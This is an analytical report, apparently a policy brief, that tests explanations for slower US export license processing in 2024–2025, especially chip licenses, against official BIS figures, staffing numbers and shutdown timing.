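No single cause explains both the rise in the official average and the slow chip licenses of 2025. Most of the rise in the official average came in 2024, before the staff departures, the reviews by senior officials and the shutdown. The suspension of early 2025 is the best-supported explanation for the Semiconductor Industry Association's (SIA) 76-day average.

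### Which causes came early enough

| Possible cause | When it applied | 60-day average for 2024 | 76-day chip average, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia controls | From February 2022 | Possible | Possible |
| Tighter chip controls | From October 2022, expanded in late 2023 | Possible | Possible |
| Firearms pause and rule | October 2023 to September 2025 | Possible | Only indirectly |
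| Suspension of licensing | From February 2025, for months | Too late | Possible |
| Reviews by senior officials | From February 2025 | Too late | Possible |
| Staff departures | From early 2025 | Too late | Possible |
| Government shutdown | October–November 2025 | Too late | Too late |

The shutdown could have affected only the 2025 average, which was 62 days. By the steady-flow estimate, about 5,200 applications were in process at any one time that year. If each of them lost the full 43 days, and the roughly 3,600 filed during the shutdown lost half that time, the average would have risen by about ten days. The Bureau of Industry and Security says reviews slowed rather than stopped, so the real effect was probably smaller. Still, without the shutdown the 2025 average might have been lower than 2024's.

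The suspension fits both the date and the size of the SIA's figure. If chip licenses for allies would otherwise have taken 38 to 47 days, the suspension needed to add only about a month to reach that figure. According to Export Compliance Daily, the agency hoped in February 2025 that processing would slowly return to normal as political appointees took up their posts. This suggests that licensing officers were waiting for direction, rather than that the agency had too few of them. But the suspension is hard to separate from senior review, since by one account it began when the acting under secretary asked to see licenses.

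### What slowed licensing in 2023 and 2024

The slowdown probably began after September 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2025 Congressional Budget Submission* (2024) gives an average of 43 days for the 29,557 applications processed from October 2022 to July 24, 2023, and 38 days for the full fiscal year, which ended that September. If both figures are right, the remaining 8,800 or so applications took about 21 days on average. BIS may have counted differently the second time, but these figures show no sign of a slowdown by that autumn.

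Export Administration, the licensing unit, had the equivalent of 191 full-time employees in fiscal 2023 and 204 filled positions at the end of fiscal 2024. The two measures differ slightly, but they show no staff loss that could explain the 2024 average.

Changes to firearms licensing are a better candidate. In late October 2023 BIS paused new licenses for many exports of civilian firearms, and a stricter rule replaced the pause at the end of May 2024. According to Miller & Chevalier, the rule brought a presumption of denial for 36 countries, license requirements for sporting shotguns and optics going to allies, more paperwork and shorter license terms. With shorter terms, exporters have to reapply more often.

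Applications for firearms and related goods made up 16% of the total in fiscal 2023. If the pause delayed half a year's worth of them by 100 days each, it added about eight days to the 2024 average. To produce the whole 22-day rise, every firearms application would have had to take about 137 days longer.

Disputes between departments are too rare to have had a large effect. In fiscal 2023, 614 cases went to the Operating Committee and 63 went on to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau agreed in 2023 to send disagreements over license conditions to dispute resolution. Even if that doubled the number of disputes, and each extra one took 180 days longer, the average processing time would have risen by only about three days.

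A change in the mix of applications also raised the average slightly. In 2024 BIS dropped many defense-related license requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom. Applications for the two countries fell by about 50% in the first three months of 2025 compared with a year earlier, an official said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says* (2025). Applications for exports to close allies tend to be approved quickly, so having fewer of them raises the average. For example, removing 2,000 applications that took 20 days each from a total of 38,000 would raise an average of 38 days to 39.

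On these fairly generous assumptions, firearms, disputes and the change for Australia and the United Kingdom account for about 12 of the 22 days. The timing of the expanded chip controls fits the delay, but BIS has not published how many applications they produced, and AI chips alone produce too few to explain much of it. The Russia controls better fit an earlier rise, from 26 days in fiscal 2021 to 37 in fiscal 2022.

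The Russia controls may have slowed licensing mainly by taking up reviewers' time. BIS worked with 38 other governments on matching restrictions, and it told Congress in its 2024 budget request that it relied on the people who decide licenses for such policy work. It asked for eight more positions, including regional specialists and intelligence analysts, to help with this work.

Part of the longer-term increase seems to come from similar applications taking longer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures on the Rise* allows a comparison between fiscal 2020 and 2023:

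| | Fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications processed | 37,895 | 37,943 |
| Share for military items once controlled by the State Department | 33% | 32% |
| Approved | 86.3% | 85.5% |
| Returned without action | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| Denied | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Average processing time | 23 days | 38 days |

The number of applications, the military share and the outcomes all changed little. Reviewers may have been checking buyers more carefully or attaching more conditions, neither of which would show in approval rates. Old computer systems are a weaker explanation, because BIS was already using its current application system, which dates from 2006, when licenses took 23 days. BIS did say in 2024 that the system was "buckling" under the workload.

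An automated tool for checking foreign buyers against government intelligence came too late to explain most of the 2024 rise. BIS introduced it in October 2024 and had used it to screen 17,500 applications by March 2025 (Miller, 2025, *BIS Touts Automated Screening Tool in Use Since October 2024*). It could have slowed some licenses in 2025 by flagging buyers that officials would previously have missed.

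### Did each employee have more applications?

If Export Administration lost a fifth of its 218 positions and replaced nobody, about 175 remained in 2025. Dividing that year's 30,500 applications among them gives 174 each, the same as in fiscal 2023. Counting people actually at work instead of funded positions doesn't help the staffing explanation:

| Period and staffing measure | Staff | Applications each | Average time |
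|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023, funded positions | 218 | 174 | 38 days |
| 2025, funded positions minus a fifth | 175 | 174 | 62 days |
| Fiscal 2023, full-time equivalents | 191 | 199 | 38 days |
| 2025, filled positions minus 40 departures | 164 | 186 | 62 days |

The 2025 rows also count everyone who left as gone from January 1, which overstates the load. So the simplest staffing argument, that fewer people each had to decide more applications, does not fit the official totals.

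However, these ratios use the applications BIS decided, not those it received. An understaffed office decides fewer applications, so its decisions per employee can stay the same while its backlog grows.

The ratios also include many people who do little or no licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request* (2025) lists 33 technical staff in the unit who determine whether past exports needed a license for enforcement cases. Others review foreign investments, survey defense suppliers or handle arms control treaties. The number of licensing officers matters more, but BIS does not appear to have published it.

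If BIS started with 100 officers and replaced none of the 15 who reportedly left, each remaining officer decided slightly fewer applications on average in 2025 than in 2023. If it started with 60, each decided about 7% more. If it started with about 76, the average did not change.

Head counts also don't measure expertise. Companies told CSIS that BIS lacked staff with enough technical knowledge of semiconductors. Losing one experienced chip engineer could delay every difficult chip application but barely change the average processing time for firearms or aircraft parts. A lack of expertise is the most plausible staffing explanation for chip exporters' delays, and the official totals can't rule it out.

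Tariff work is harder to assess as a cause. BIS was already doing it in fiscal 2023, when it processed about 72,000 requests to exempt steel and aluminum products from tariffs, nearly twice the number of license applications. Even with that workload, it processed licenses in 38 days on average. The tariff investigations of 2025 may, however, need more senior and technical staff than those requests did.

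Some of the reduction in licensing staff may also have been intentional. In its 2026 budget request, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it planned a "leaner organization" within Export Administration. It intended to cut unnecessary license requirements and focus staff on the riskiest exports. If employees left before the bureau cut those requirements, the remaining staff would have had too much work for a while.

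### Did decisions fall more than applications?

If exporters had simply submitted fewer applications, decisions should have fallen by about the same percentage as applications. A larger fall in decisions would mean that applications were being held up inside the government. Bloomberg's unnamed sources implied such a gap, with applications down 15% and decisions down about 25%.

Official totals can't confirm the gap because BIS has not published a total for 2024. Warren instead compared 2025 with the average for 2019 through 2023 and found a 20% drop. The table shows how much the gap depends on the missing total. It assumes that BIS kept pace with new applications in 2024 and that new applications then fell by 15%.

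| Applications in 2024 | Received in 2025 | Decided in 2025 | Growth in the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,900 | 30,500 | 30,500 | None |
| 37,900, as in fiscal 2023 | 32,250 | 30,500 | About 1,750 |
| 40,700, implied by a 25% fall in decisions | 34,600 | 30,500 | About 4,100 |

In the last two cases, BIS received 184 to 198 applications per remaining position, 6% to 14% more than the 174 it processed per position in 2023. A staffing shortage is therefore possible, but it would be modest.

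A growing backlog would not by itself show who or what caused it. A complete stop in licensing during the shutdown could explain even the largest estimate of the backlog, and so could staff shortages, senior reviews or policy holds.

Some companies in the US-China Business Council's July 2026 survey had been waiting one to two years for decisions on their applications. They must have applied by July 2025, before the shutdown began, so the shutdown may have lengthened their waits but did not start them.

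### Are the delays mainly about China?

Either a policy hold or careful review of difficult cases could explain the long waits for licenses to export to China. CSIS raised both possibilities when it reported that companies for which China was a primary market waited longer.

Applications for China are a small share of the total, which limits how much they can explain the rise in the official average. Licensing officers decided 189,814 applications from fiscal 2018 through 2022, and 24,048 of them, about 13%, were for China, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024). At that share, China applications would have had to take about 174 days longer on average to raise the overall average by 22 days. Since China licenses already took about 90 days in 2022, their average would have had to reach roughly 260 days.

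Waits that long are common in the 2026 surveys, but the official average had already risen in 2024. The average also leaves out undecided applications, so a hold on China exports could severely affect companies and still explain little of the published increase.

A cause limited to China can't directly explain why chip licenses for Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took 76 days. The general suspension also applied to other countries, and staff losses and reviews of nearly every license could have slowed exports to allies too.

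For some China cases, a policy hold is clearly a better explanation for the delay than technical difficulty. Nvidia said officials had already promised it H20 licenses. If they had, technical difficulty probably didn't cause the wait that followed. Most exporters can't point to such a promise, so their cases are harder to classify.

### The records that would decide it

The most useful evidence would be the number of days each application spent at each stage, because the competing causes should delay applications at different stages.

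| Cause | Where the extra days should appear |
|---|---|
| Too few licensing officers | Before an officer is assigned, and during the officer's review |
| Review by senior officials | Between the officer's sign-off and the final decision, for most goods and countries |
| Policy hold | At any stage, but for particular goods or countries and often from a common date |
| Shutdown | At every stage, in October and November 2025 |
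| Harder mix of applications | In technical and interagency review, with little change for similar applications |

Companies' accounts to CSIS fit more than one row. They described long periods before BIS assigned a licensing officer, which suggests a staff shortage. Several also said that applications for certain countries, mainly China, seemed to be stuck at final approval while staff waited for guidance from the bureau's leaders. Both explanations could apply, either to different applications or to the same one at different times.

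The records should also show separately how long applications spent at the Defense, Energy and State departments. BIS has not published those times for recent years. If one of those departments had become slower, adding licensing officers at BIS would not fix the problem.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has published part of such a breakdown before. Its separate averages for fiscal 2002 showed that applications it decided alone took 11 days, down from 12, while those it referred to other departments remained the challenge.

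A full answer would need the dates for every application from 2023 through 2025, including pending ones, and any permitted pauses. It would also need filing dates, to show whether the Bureau of Industry and Security registers complete applications "promptly", as its *Procedures for processing license applications* requires. Monthly counts of licensing officers and applications received would show whether delays grew as staff left.

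Those dates could show different causes of delay for two licenses that each took 76 days. One application might have waited 50 days for an officer and then moved quickly, which would support the staffing explanation. The other might have had every recommendation by day 25 and then waited 51 days for a final signature, in which case more licensing officers would not have helped.
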